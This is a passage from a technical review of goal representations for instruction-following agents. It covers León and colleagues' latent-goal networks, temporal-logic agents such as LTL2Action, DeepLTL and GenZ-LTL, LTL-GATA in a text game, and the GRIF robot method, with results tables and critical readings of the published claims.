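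The other world, MiniGrid, has coloured shapes, and the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward. The instructions are text, so the agent has to learn which words go with which colours and shapes. The test instructions are also new in a different way, because they use familiar words in unfamiliar roles. For example, if "avoid orange lava" is a test instruction, the words "orange" and "lava" appeared in training only in instructions to reach orange lava.

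In Minecraft, an agent can in principle handle a new object by matching its picture in the instruction to the same picture on the map. MiniGrid's instructions use words, so the agent has to separate what a word refers to from what it has usually been told to do with that object.

The agents trained on square maps between 7 and 10 tiles wide, for 70 million steps in Minecraft and 50 million in MiniGrid. León and colleagues then froze them and tested them on 500 maps at each of three sizes: 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 22 × 22. The two larger sizes were new to every agent.

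They built both designs with four different central modules, which gives eight networks:

- a single fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, as a simple baseline
- a relation net, which processes objects in pairs
- an attention network, which learns which parts of the input to weigh most heavily
- PrediNet, in which each of 32 heads uses attention to pick out two features of the input, subtracts one from the other and also outputs their positions

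All eight used the same encoder and output layers within each world, and the same learning algorithm.

### Results with new instructions

The scores below are average rewards with new instructions, not success rates. A score of 100 equals the reward of the best single run on maps of the same size in the same world, so scores for different map sizes are not directly comparable. In each cell, the standard design's score comes before the arrow and the latent-goal design's score comes after it.

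| Central module | Minecraft 7 × 7 | Minecraft 14 × 14 | Minecraft 22 × 22 | MiniGrid 7 × 7 | MiniGrid 14 × 14 | MiniGrid 22 × 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 21.1 → 24.7 | 32.0 → 35.4 | 37.8 → 41.3 | 14.1 → 21.6 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 21.6 → 22.5 |
| Relation net | 3.2 → 4.2 | 7.9 → 11.5 | 8.3 → 10.7 | 18.7 → 21.8 | 27.5 → 29.2 | 24.3 → 25.1 |
| Attention | 36.6 → 31.6 | 45.8 → 41.8 | 49.2 → 51.5 | 9.2 → 15.4 | 21.9 → 24.0 | 22.7 → 25.4 |
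| PrediNet | 16.1 → 29.5 | 31.9 → 51.7 | 38.0 → 65.3 | 15.9 → 26.1 | 25.6 → 30.6 | 24.1 → 29.7 |
| Random movement | 3.7 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 13.6 |

On the largest maps, the best latent-goal network beat the best standard network by 65.3 to 49.2 in Minecraft and by 29.7 to 24.3 in MiniGrid. The latent-goal version scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons between networks with the same central module. Both exceptions involved the attention network in Minecraft. On the smallest Minecraft maps, the standard attention network had the highest score of the eight networks, 36.6.

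The advantage is less general than the count of 22 suggests. In Minecraft, the relation net scored about the same as random movement or worse on every map size in both designs, so its three small gains there mean little. PrediNet was the only network with a large gain on the largest Minecraft maps, at 27.3 points. The fully connected and attention networks gained 3.5 and 2.3 points, about as much as chance variation between training runs could produce.

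The MiniGrid result is also less certain than the Minecraft one. The 16-point lead in Minecraft is more than six times its standard error, judging by the spread of the ten runs that León and colleagues report for each network. The 5-point lead in MiniGrid is only about twice its standard error, and is between the best of four networks and the best of four others. On the smallest MiniGrid maps, PrediNet shows a clearer improvement over its own standard version, from 15.9 to 26.1.

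Neither design came close to handling instructions that use familiar words in new roles. On the largest MiniGrid maps, the standard attention network scored 54.9 with training instructions, the highest of the eight, but only 22.7 with new instructions. The score of its latent-goal version fell almost as much, from 53.3 to 25.4.

### Whether the benefit depends on the network

León and colleagues checked their results with a two-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the central module, the design and the interaction between them. An interaction would mean that the benefit of the latent-goal design depends on the central module. Each effect's F value compares the variation due to that effect with the variation between runs of the same network.

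The written discussion reports a significant interaction in MiniGrid but not in Minecraft, while the appendix tables show the reverse. In the tables, the interaction for Minecraft with training instructions has a very large F value of 31.27, and the two MiniGrid values, 1.86 and 0.53, are not significant.

The main results support the tables. With new instructions on the largest maps, the published means and standard deviations give an interaction F value of about 25 in Minecraft and 0.7 in MiniGrid; values above roughly 2.7 are significant. The individual scores suggest the same, since PrediNet gained far more than the other networks in Minecraft and all four gained a little in MiniGrid. The discussion is therefore wrong that the choice of network made no difference to the benefit in Minecraft.

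In a smaller discrepancy, the main results list ten runs for both MiniGrid and Minecraft, but the significance thresholds in the MiniGrid table correspond to half as many runs as in Minecraft. If there were only five MiniGrid runs, the 5-point lead on the largest maps would be about 1.4 times its standard error, which is weak evidence.

### Hierarchical networks

León and colleagues applied the same idea to a network with several levels by replacing the final recurrent layer with a BRIM (bidirectional recurrent independent mechanisms), which arranges small recurrent modules in two layers. Each layer has six modules of 50 units. At each step, an attention mechanism selects four modules in each layer, and only those can communicate with the other layer.

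In the latent-goal version, the bottom layer receives the observation and the instruction. The top layer receives a description of the observation computed without the instruction, so it can get information about the task only from the layer below. This restricted communication between layers replaces the 16-unit bottleneck.

A fair comparison has to allow for the extra input to the top layer, which might help whatever it contained. León and colleagues therefore included a version with a residual connection, which gives the top layer a direct copy of what the bottom layer receives, including information about the instruction. With new instructions on the largest maps, the scores were:

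| Network | Minecraft | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BRIM | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| BRIM with residual connection | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| BRIM with latent goal | 58.4 | 30.3 |

The extra connection explains some of the improvement over the plain network, but the latent-goal version gained a further 17.7 points in Minecraft and 5.0 in MiniGrid. It also had the highest average at every other map size, though some of its leads were tiny. On the smallest MiniGrid maps, it scored 17.1 against 16.7 for the residual version, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 3.6 over five runs. This difference does not support the claim of a significant improvement in all settings.

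The BRIM results also make it harder to say how narrow a goal channel needs to be. Four active modules of 50 units can together output 200 numbers, many more than the 16 in the other networks. Selecting which modules communicate may restrict information differently than a narrow layer does, but this experiment does not measure how much information gets through.

### Which parts of the design matter

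León and colleagues tested the two conditions of the design separately, using PrediNet in Minecraft with five runs of each version. They varied the width of the goal vector and built a version that computed the state vector with access to the instruction. The table also includes the standard PrediNet from the main experiment for comparison.

| Version of PrediNet | New instructions, 7 × 7 | New instructions, 22 × 22 | Training instructions, 22 × 22 |
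|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 16.1 | 38.0 | 48.7 |
| Latent goal, 4 units | 26.0 | 58.3 | 74.8 |
| Latent goal, 16 units | 25.3 | 61.8 | 86.1 |
| Latent goal, 64 units | 19.1 | 38.1 | 64.2 |
| Latent goal, 256 units | 25.4 | 41.2 | 71.7 |
| Latent goal, 16 units, state vector sees the task | 23.0 | 44.4 | 52.8 |

Both conditions matter on the largest maps. With new instructions, the networks with 4 and 16 units did about equally well, and those with 64 and 256 did little better than the standard network. Giving the state vector access to the task lowered the score from 61.8 to 44.4. These results are the best evidence that the design's restrictions help, because the networks being compared all have two central modules. The main experiment compares a network with two central modules to one with a single module, so the extra capacity could explain part of the difference.

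The 256-unit network's results fit the explanation for the bottleneck particularly well. It scored 71.7 with training instructions, compared with 48.7 for the standard network, but the two scored almost the same with new instructions. León and colleagues suggest that a wide goal vector lets the agent rely on information specific to the training objects, which doesn't help when the objects change.

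Their explanation for the state vector, that it generalises because it cannot indicate which objects are beneficial or dangerous, is less complete. Keeping the task out of the vector seems to have helped agents cope with larger maps at least as much as with new instructions. On the largest maps, including the task lowered the score by 33 points with training instructions and by 17 with new ones. On 7 × 7 maps, a familiar size, it lowered the score by only about 2 points with new instructions. If their explanation were complete, including the task should have done the most harm when the objects were new.

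On the smallest maps, the 256-unit version and the version whose state vector received the task both stayed well above the standard network's 16.1. Each version relaxes only one of the two conditions, so the gain could come from either the remaining condition or the second central module.

In another set of tests, parts of PrediNet were removed or replaced to find out why it benefited so much more than the other networks. Without the subtraction step, the latent-goal PrediNet scored 46.4 with new instructions on the largest Minecraft maps, compared with 65.3 for the full version in the main experiment and 51.5 for the latent-goal attention network. Without the positions of the features, it scored 56.4. Replacing one of the two central modules with an attention network gave 45.2 or 51.6, depending on the module, though on the smallest maps one of these mixed networks scored 36.6, more than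 the full PrediNet.

León and colleagues argue that subtraction encourages PrediNet to represent the scene as separate, reusable pieces. In the standard design, the recurrent layer has to relate all these pieces to each other, which recurrent layers do poorly. Separating the goal from the state makes this easier. Subtraction may also help for a simpler reason. In Minecraft, the instruction shows a picture of the object, and subtracting two feature vectors is an easy way to check whether they match, even if the object is new. The two explanations are compatible, and the tests do not distinguish between them.

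### True, partial and deceptive instructions

An agent might earn a good average reward without understanding every part of its instruction, for example by heading for the goal while ignoring what it should avoid. León and colleagues tested this in Minecraft by changing the instruction while keeping the rewards fixed.

The rewards always corresponded to "avoid c until you reach p", where c and p were objects that the agents had not seen in training. The agents received one of three instructions: the true one, a partial one ("reach p"), or a deceptive one ("move through c until you reach p"). Random movement scored 12.5 regardless of the instruction.

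| Network | True | Partial | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Relation net, standard | 14.0 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Relation net, latent goal | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Attention, standard | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet, standard | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

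An agent that follows the instruction should do best when the instruction is true and worse when the warning is missing. With the deceptive instruction it should do worse than random movement, because it will deliberately walk through objects that reduce its reward. The latent-goal PrediNet clearly shows this pattern. The standard PrediNet scored slightly lower with the true instruction than with the partial one, so the warning about a new object did not help it. The instruction still affected its behavior, since its score fell to 8.2 when it was told to move through c.

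The latent-goal design did not help every network follow the warning. It raised the fully connected network's score with the true instruction from 44.6 to 70.6, the best result in the test, but lowered the attention network's from 55.8 to 43.8. With the deceptive instruction, the latent-goal attention network scored 15.0, higher than random movement would score. León and colleagues count it as passing, although their stated rule requires a score below random.

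Average scores can hide differences in what agents have learned. On the largest maps, the attention network with a latent goal had a slightly higher reward than the standard attention network, 51.5 to 49.2, but it was worse at avoiding a new object when told to. The fully connected network with a latent goal did best at this kind of instruction but scored well below PrediNet across the full range of tasks.

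The test resembles an instruction swap, but it changes only the safety condition and keeps the target p the same. It shows that these agents respond to what they are told to avoid or move through, but it doesn't check whether they would go to a different target in the same map.

León and colleagues consider this the first evidence that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning can learn negation in its ordinary logical sense and apply it to new instructions. In earlier experiments, "not p" meant something closer to "get something other than p". Here it means that p must be false, and an agent can satisfy it by staying off p while looking for something else.

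### What the goal vector might contain

The latent-goal design makes information about the task easy to locate because the state vector has no access to the instruction. If changing the instruction changes what the agent does, the difference must have passed through L_g. The control test therefore shows that, at least in the networks that responded to the change, L_g carries information about the instruction and the agent's behaviour depends on that information.

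The scores do not show what form the information in L_g takes. The latent goal could be the same in the red room and the green room of the motivating example, as hoped. L_g could equally contain a compressed copy of the instruction, "red square" or "green square", and leave the recurrent layer to find the square in the state vector.

León and colleagues did not decode L_g, so the idea behind the two rooms remains untested. Researchers could test it directly, and fairly simply, by recording the 16 numbers in many pairs of rooms that differ only in the colour of the named square, then checking whether the two sets are closer together than in pairs where the square has the same colour but a different position. They could also patch L_g from one room into another to see whether it encodes a position or a colour.

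The narrow layer does not guarantee an abstract goal either. Its sixteen numbers, stored in the usual 32-bit format, take up 512 bits, but fewer than 18 bits are enough to give each of 200,000 training tasks its own label, so even a single unit could in principle identify every task. Networks trained by gradient descent are unlikely to pack information so tightly or read it back reliably, and the results with 64 and 256 units show that width matters in practice. But width controls information only indirectly, whereas Goyal and colleagues penalize the number of bits about the goal.

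Another way to set a firm limit is to make the code discrete. *Discrete Compositional Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* does this for goals given as observations instead of instructions. A code of four symbols, each chosen from 16 possibilities, can carry at most 16 bits, however the network uses it. Such a limit would not determine whether those bits describe the object or its location.

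### What the agents did not have to learn

The agents had the help of an event detector that always reported correctly what they had reached, and of rewards that followed exactly from the formula. With a less reliable detector, an agent could pick up the axe and still be told to find it, or move on to the next task without having found anything. During training, it could also be rewarded for the wrong behaviour. León and colleagues leave open how well their agents would generalise under these conditions.

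Each formula also had only one meaning. The agent had to find the objects it named, but never had to work out which of several things a person might have meant, or whether "avoid grass" allows one step on a narrow strip of it. A goal channel that works well with such instructions might be less useful when the agent must also work out what the goal is.

In Minecraft, León and colleagues fitted the encoder to the world by designing it to process 9 × 9 tiles separately and reduce each one to a single number. This keeps the pictures in the instruction apart from the map, so the network can compute a state vector without access to the task. Doing this with a camera image would be much harder, because objects in it overlap and change size.

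The encoder probably also helped the agents to recognise new objects. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2022), in *Agent, Do You See It Now?*, found that choosing a convolutional encoder suited to the environment may matter more than training a generic one in that environment. The comparison between the two designs is not biased by this, because they shared an encoder, but the scores with new objects show what a latent goal adds when the encoder already suits the environment.

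Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. León's June 2023 CV lists an earlier workshop version of the study but no later paper on latent goals, and gives January 2024 as the expected end of León's PhD. Research on agents that follow temporal-logic instructions has continued, with more attention to the structure of the instruction. For example, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a sequence of logical conditions so that it can account for future subgoals, whereas León and colleagues' agents receive only the current task.

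## Experiments with longer logical instructions

An agent that has to do several things in order needs to know which it has already done, and it often can't tell from its current view. León and colleagues designed their agent so that an ordinary program tracks the steps and gives the network one at a time, but they tested it only on single-step instructions. Other researchers have tested agents on much longer instructions. They also mostly use a program to track the steps, and their agents differ mainly in how much of the remaining instruction the network receives.

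### What remains after each event

The simplest way to track an agent's progress through an instruction is formula progression, which rewrites the instruction after every step to leave only what the agent still has to do. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) uses it to train agents on instructions written in temporal logic.

"Get wood, then reach the workbench, and never touch lava" becomes

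F(wood ∧ F bench) ∧ G ¬lava,

where F means "eventually", G "always", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not". After each step, a program replaces each named event with true or false, according to the event detector. F and G also concern the future, so they need rules of their own. If φ′ is what remains of φ after the present step, then

F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.

Under the first rule, the agent either satisfies φ starting now or must still satisfy it later. Under the second, φ must hold now and continue to hold.

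When the agent picks up wood, "wood" becomes true and F bench stays as it is, so wood ∧ F bench reduces to F bench. The rule for F then gives F bench ∨ F(wood ∧ F bench). Both alternatives require reaching the workbench, and the first requires nothing else, so the program shortens this to F bench.

| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| Start | F(wood ∧ F bench) ∧ G ¬lava |
| Workbench, before any wood | F(wood ∧ F bench) ∧ G ¬lava |
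| Wood | F bench ∧ G ¬lava |
| Workbench, after wood | G ¬lava |
| Lava, at any point | false |

An agent told to collect wood, then reach the workbench, and never touch lava can't complete the instruction, because it could still touch lava after reaching the workbench. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of +1 when the instruction's formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, so the agent would never earn the +1. The formula ¬lava U (wood ∧ (¬lava U bench)) can be completed because it requires the agent to avoid lava only until it reaches the workbench.

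Progression also makes learning easier. The reward for reaching the workbench depends on whether the agent collected wood earlier, so an agent given only the original instruction must remember whether it did. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that receives the state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that receives the whole history. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the detector is always right.

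### Encoding the remaining formula

In LTL2Action, a graph neural network turns the remaining formula into a vector, the goal code, by passing information up the formula's tree from the named events to the outermost operator. A separate encoder processes the observation, and the policy combines the two outputs. The goal code therefore depends on the instruction and the detected events, but not directly on the observation. For example, the code doesn't change while the agent walks towards the wood, and it is the same wherever the wood is.

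Vaezipoor and colleagues tested this on a 7 × 7 grid of letters, with instructions to reach some letters in order while avoiding others. The scores below are average rewards on new formulas, so 1 means the agent always succeeded.

| Agent | As complex as in training | Up to 6 levels deep (3 in training) | 3 parallel parts (2 in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, remaining formula | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
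| Recurrent network, remaining formula | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network, original formula | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Next step only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The comparison between the two recurrent agents is the clearest evidence that progression helps. On formulas like those in training, the agent with progression scored 0.89 and the agent without it scored 0.32. The latter could in principle have used its memory to track its own progress, but it mostly failed to learn to do so. Progression was not enough for longer formulas, where the choice of encoder mattered just as much.

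### Reusing skills

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) splits the policies learned for the training formulas into skills and uses no learned goal code. It labels each skill with what the skill achieves and what stays true until then. For example, "reach the axe without touching wood" and "reach the axe" are different skills, because only the first is safe when the instruction forbids touching wood at that stage.

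For a new formula, a program builds an automaton, a diagram of the stages of the task with arrows for the events that lead from one stage to another. It deletes the arrows that no known skill can safely follow and looks for a path to the end of the task. At each stage, the agent runs whichever suitable skill is most likely to succeed from its current position. The instruction and past events determine which skills are suitable.

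After training on 50 formulas, the LTL-Transfer agent completed more than 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a safety rule. The formula encoder from LTL2Action, trained on the same 50, broke rules about as often as random movement did. That encoder was designed to learn from a huge number of formulas, so this comparison mostly shows how much less training LTL-Transfer needs. The LTL-Transfer agent avoids breaking rules partly by stopping when no safe path exists. Liu and colleagues estimate each skill's chance of success by running it from every position on the map, and they would have to repeat this for a new map.

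### Conditioning on the whole sequence

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, also start from an automaton, but they give the network a whole path through it. The path for the wood example begins

(reach wood, avoid lava), (reach bench, avoid lava), …

and then repeats a stage in which the agent only has to keep off lava. This lets the agent follow instructions that never end. A recurrent network reads the sequence backwards, so that the current step comes last and has the most influence on the resulting code.

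The agent uses its observation to choose a sequence, although the code does not depend on the observation. If the instruction is to reach green or yellow and never touch blue, there are two sequences. The agent estimates its chance of completing each from its current position and picks the one with the higher chance, so it can choose yellow when blue blocks the way to green. It chooses again only when an event moves the automaton to a new stage.

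Jackermeier and Abate trained the agent on random sequences, without any formulas. On eleven complex formulas in the letter grid and in a simulated arena of coloured zones, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes, compared with 14% to 93% for LTL2Action. LTL2Action's earlier score of 0.98 came from formulas of the kind it had trained on, so these lower scores are consistent with it.

Three later agents change what the network receives:

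- StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, builds the code for each step from its logical parts and lets later steps adjust the code for the current one. After training on combinations of at most two conditions, it completed 77% to 97% of episodes on six tasks that combined three. DeepLTL completed 4% to 78%.
- SemLTL, by Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, describes the current stage of the automaton by the meaning of the formulas attached to it, so that equivalent stages of different tasks get the same code.
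- GenZ-LTL, by Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the network one step at a time and expresses that step by filtering the observation. In the coloured arena, the network receives the distances to the zone it should reach and to the nearest zone it should avoid, without their colours.

The filter in GenZ-LTL is a hand-coded version of the function f(o, ℓ) that a latent-goal agent is supposed to learn. A filter of this kind would give the network identical inputs in the two rooms with the red and green squares. In the other agents, the code depends only on the instruction and the detected events.

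*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared these agents using the same training algorithm and observation encoders wherever the designs allowed. It also included GCRL-LTL, an older method that plans a whole sequence but gives its policy only the next event to reach. For instructions that can be finished, the table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent completed the instruction, averaged over ten training runs.

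| Agent | What the network receives about the goal | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Remaining formula | 42 | 43 | 4 | 34 |
| SemLTL | Meaning of the current stage | 79 | 83 | 51 | 83 |
| DeepLTL | Whole sequence | 87 | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| StructLTL | Whole sequence | 90 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| GCRL-LTL | Next event | 94 | 93 | 55 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | Current step | 93 | 96 | 45 | 84 |
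| GenZ-LTL, filtered observation | Current step, as a filter | 99 | 100 | 100 | – |

Comparing GenZ-LTL with and without its filter comes close to directly testing whether a goal representation should depend on the observation. On a task where a simulated robot arm had to touch coloured zones, filtering raised success from 45% to 100%, a gain much larger than the variation between training runs. The version with the filter also kept performing well as Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate added more colours, while every other agent got worse. They think the other agents had trouble linking each colour's name to the right part of the observation, which the filter does for the network.

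This is good evidence that an observation-dependent goal helps if someone supplies the right one, but it is little evidence of whether a network can learn one. The filter also helps by removing irrelevant zones from view. It requires an observation with separate parts for each named thing, which the warehouse did not provide, so the filtered version could not run there.

### Dead ends

Despite its high scores, an agent that pursues one step at a time can trap itself. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent:

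```
+--------------+--------------+
| blue    red  | blue   green |
|              |              |
+----- door ---+--- door -----+
             agent
```

The instruction is either "go to blue, then red" or "go to blue, then green". An agent that receives only the current step gets "go to blue" in both cases. Either room satisfies that step, so the agent can't tell which one it will need later and ends up in the wrong one half the time. If the goal code covers the whole instruction, the code differs between the two cases from the start, and the agent can choose the correct room.

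As at the junction of the T-maze, the right action at the doors depends on one bit of information about the goal, and the code "go to blue" doesn't contain that bit. León and colleagues' agents would have the same problem. LTL-Transfer could too, because it picks the skill most likely to complete the next step without checking where that skill will leave the agent.

Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate tested longer versions of the problem. Their agent steps onto one of two conveyor belts that it can't leave, and only the last of k targets determines which belt is right. The success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL fell to 50% as soon as there was more than one target. The agents that received the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 targets.

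However, an agent that receives the whole task does not necessarily plan ahead. In another test, entering a purple zone made all the green zones disappear. StructLTL succeeded in 92.7% of episodes and DeepLTL in 83.6%, compared with 70.0% for GenZ-LTL. SemLTL succeeded in only 67.5% and LTL2Action in 44.2%. Both had the information they needed to avoid purple when green came later, but their networks had not learned to use it well enough.

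### Instructions in a text game

An agent can ignore its instructions even when they contain the information it needs. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines GATA, then a leading agent for such games. In the paper's cooking game, the agent has to find a cookbook, read the recipe, prepare the ingredients and eat the meal. It earns points for following the recipe but none for reading it.

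GATA performed about equally well when Tuli and colleagues trained it with the instructions removed. It opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, so it usually didn't know what it was supposed to cook. Forcing it to read the cookbook on the first move did not help either. GATA keeps a graph of facts about the game, and after reading the recipe this graph could contain entries such as "apple needs cut". The goal information was present, but the agent's behaviour hardly depended on it. (Some robot policies neglect their instructions in a similar way.)

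Tuli and colleagues then built LTL-GATA, which translates the instructions into temporal logic and gives the policy the remaining formula as an extra input. A recipe becomes a list of conditions that must eventually be true, and each disappears from the list once the agent has met it. LTL-GATA scored more points and finished more games than GATA. On games with one ingredient to cut and cook, the ratio of success rate to share of available points was about 82% for LTL-GATA and about 60% for GATA, so LTL-GATA was also less likely to leave a meal half-made.

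Translating the instructions was not enough by itself, since LTL-GATA without progression did worse than the agents it was meant to improve on. Tuli and colleagues also rewarded the agent for completing instructions and ended the game when it violated one, for example by not opening the cookbook immediately. Either change alone got the agent to read the recipe, but without either one it stopped reading and did only about as well as GATA.

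The most informative comparison is between GATA when forced to read the cookbook and LTL-GATA without the extra reward. Both read the recipe and were trained with only the game's own points as reward, but only LTL-GATA benefited from the recipe. This suggests that an up-to-date list of the remaining steps helps an agent use its instructions. The evidence is limited because each result comes from three training runs and 20 test games, and the two agents differ in how they encode text.

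### When the event detector is wrong

Progression depends on the detector, and false reports do more harm than missed events. If the detector misses the wood, a later detection can correct the mistake. A false report of wood reduces the formula to "reach the workbench", with no record that the agent needed wood. A false report of lava makes the whole formula false and ends the task.

Such errors add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly reports wood in 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

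One remedy is to keep probabilities for the possible stages of the task instead of committing to one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it has just picked up wood. The detector reports wood 90% of the time when it is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. After a report, the probability of wood is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

Ordinary progression would now send the agent to the workbench, but an agent that knows it has only a 49% chance of holding wood could check first.

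*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the stage of the task as something the agent cannot directly observe. A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies the reward for each transition. The study's algorithms learned faster and earned more reward by using the machine's structure, even when detection was uncertain.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) also learn the machine itself from unreliable reports. Their agent maintains a belief about its current stage and learns a new machine when its experience no longer seems to fit the old one. Across several levels of noise, it performed about as well as agents given a handwritten machine, and better than a recurrent network that learned from its history without one. However, the method learns the stages of a particular task,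 but an agent that follows instructions has to cope with noise in tasks it has never seen.

LTL-GATA comes closer to that situation because it uses GATA's learned graph as its detector. The graph was highly accurate in the cooking game, so the results don't show how the agent would handle frequent errors. However, a detector can also fail because it lacks a concept. The graph originally had no way to record that the agent had read the cookbook, so the first instruction could not count as complete until Tuli and colleagues added this to the graph's training data.

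Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate compare six methods, all of which assume an accurate detector with access to information about the world that the agent may not have. They list learned and uncertain detectors among the main open problems.

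## Robot experiments: learning goals from language and images

Robots that take English instructions and see through a camera usually have no event detector and no program that splits a task into steps, so they have to learn from recorded examples what the words refer to and what the scene should look like once the task is done. Several research groups have built robot systems that learn to form an explicit goal vector this way, but the systems use images at different stages. In some, images shape the goal vector only during training, and the robot later computes it from the words alone. Others compute it from the words and the current image together, and recompute it as the scene changes.

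### GRIF: matching an instruction to a change in the scene

Collecting instructions takes a lot of work because a person has to write one for each recording, but the last frame of any recording can serve as a goal image without extra labeling, since it shows a goal that the robot reached. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He et al., 2023) uses these goal images to train a policy that follows instructions, mostly on recordings that have no instructions.

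The GRIF method has three networks. A language encoder turns the instruction ℓ into a vector f(ℓ). An image encoder turns a start image s₀ and a goal image g into a vector h(s₀, g) of the same size. The policy π(a | s, z) receives the current image s and a task vector z, which can come from either encoder. If both encoders give similar vectors for the same task, the policy can train on goal images and later follow instructions in English.

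The image encoder receives the start image because most instructions describe a change. "Move the metal pan to the left" doesn't determine what the final image looks like, and a final image of the pan in the middle of the table doesn't show which way the pan moved.

GRIF learns to match the two kinds of vector with a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity between things that belong together and penalises it between things that do not. For an instruction from a labelled recording, the loss is

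L = −log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / ( exp(C⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ⁻/τ) ) ].

C⁺ is the cosine similarity between the instruction's vector and the vector for its own pair of images. Each Cᵢ⁻ is the similarity between the instruction's vector and the vector for a pair from another recording, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. A corresponding term compares the pair of images with the right instruction and several wrong ones.

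Suppose the instruction is "put the spoon on the towel". The instruction's vector has similarity 0.9 with the matching images, 0.5 with images in which the spoon ends up in a pot, and 0.1 with images of a towel moving sideways. With τ = 0.2, the three exponentials are about 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6. The correct pair gets 90.0/103.8 = 0.87 of the total, and the loss is 0.14. If the spoon-in-pot images also had similarity 0.9, the correct pair's share would fall to 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.70. Training therefore pushes the vectors for those two tasks apart.

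Some of the wrong examples need to come from the same scene as the correct one. Otherwise, the encoders could reduce the loss by recognising which objects are on the table, without learning what the instruction means. Myers and colleagues therefore fill half of each batch of 256 with recordings in the order they were stored, because neighbouring recordings tend to show the same scene.

Both encoders start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP normally takes one image, so to let it take two, Myers and colleagues duplicate the weights of its first layer and halve them. They train the encoders on the labelled recordings, then freeze the encoders and train the policy by imitation on all the recordings.

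### What GRIF's results depend on

The training data contained 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without. The test used a real robot arm in three toy-kitchen scenes, with 15 instructions that were not in the training data and five or ten attempts at each. The averages below come from the published success rates for each instruction.

| Method | How it uses the recordings without instructions | Average success |
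|---|---|---|
| GRIF | Goal images, explicitly matched to language | 81% |
| BC-Z (adapted) | Goal images, with a loss that pulls matching vectors together | 45% |
| LLfP | Goal images, with a shared policy but no matching loss | 30% |
| R3M | Goal images, through a frozen image encoder | 0% |
| LCBC | Not at all | 0% |

GRIF did significantly better than every other method on 8 of the 15 instructions and about as well as the next best on the rest. When the other methods failed, the robot often reached for the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place.

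This comparison changes more than the goal representation, because GRIF started from CLIP and the others did not. Removing parts of GRIF gives a better idea of what each contributes. Myers and colleagues did this for eight of the instructions:

| Version of GRIF | Average success, 8 instructions |
|---|---|
| Full system, frozen encoders | 74% |
| Encoders trained together with the policy | 71% |
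| Labelled recordings only | 48% |
| Image encoder sees the goal but not the start | 41% |
| No contrastive loss | 41% |
| No CLIP | 8% |

For a theory of goal representations, the most useful comparison is with the version without the start image. It uses the same data, pretraining and kind of policy as the full method, but matches the instruction to a final image instead of a change. Myers and colleagues write that this version fails almost completely, but its success rates on individual instructions range from 10% to 70%. Losing a third of all attempts is still good evidence that matching changes works better.

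CLIP matters even more. Without it, GRIF scored 8% on the same eight instructions, below BC-Z (34%) and LLfP (19%), which also didn't use CLIP. So the contrastive loss alone can't explain GRIF's lead over the other methods. The loss helps when the encoders already capture some of how words relate to pictures.

The ablations also contradict Myers and colleagues' conclusion that a policy needs unlabelled recordings to have any success with new instructions, since GRIF reached 48% without them. They drew that conclusion because LCBC, which learned only from labelled recordings, scored zero. The unlabelled recordings did help, mostly by improving the robot's movements rather than its choice of object.

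A separate test checked whether the language vector identifies the right task. Given an instruction and 256 pairs of images, the encoders ranked the correct pair among the top five 86% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. With only 1,000 labelled recordings, the figure was 52%. This is evidence, independent of how well the robot moves, that the vector contains information about the task.

At test time, the language encoder receives only the instruction, so its vector doesn't depend on the scene and stays the same until the robot stops. The start image affects the vector only through the encoder's training, and the policy still has to find the objects named in the instruction. GRIF's vectors group tasks by how people describe them, whereas the bisimulation approach groups pairs of states and goals by their rewards and dynamics. Because the vector has to match the difference between two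 images, it is poorly suited to instructions about manner, such as "pour the water slowly".

### Linking goals across time

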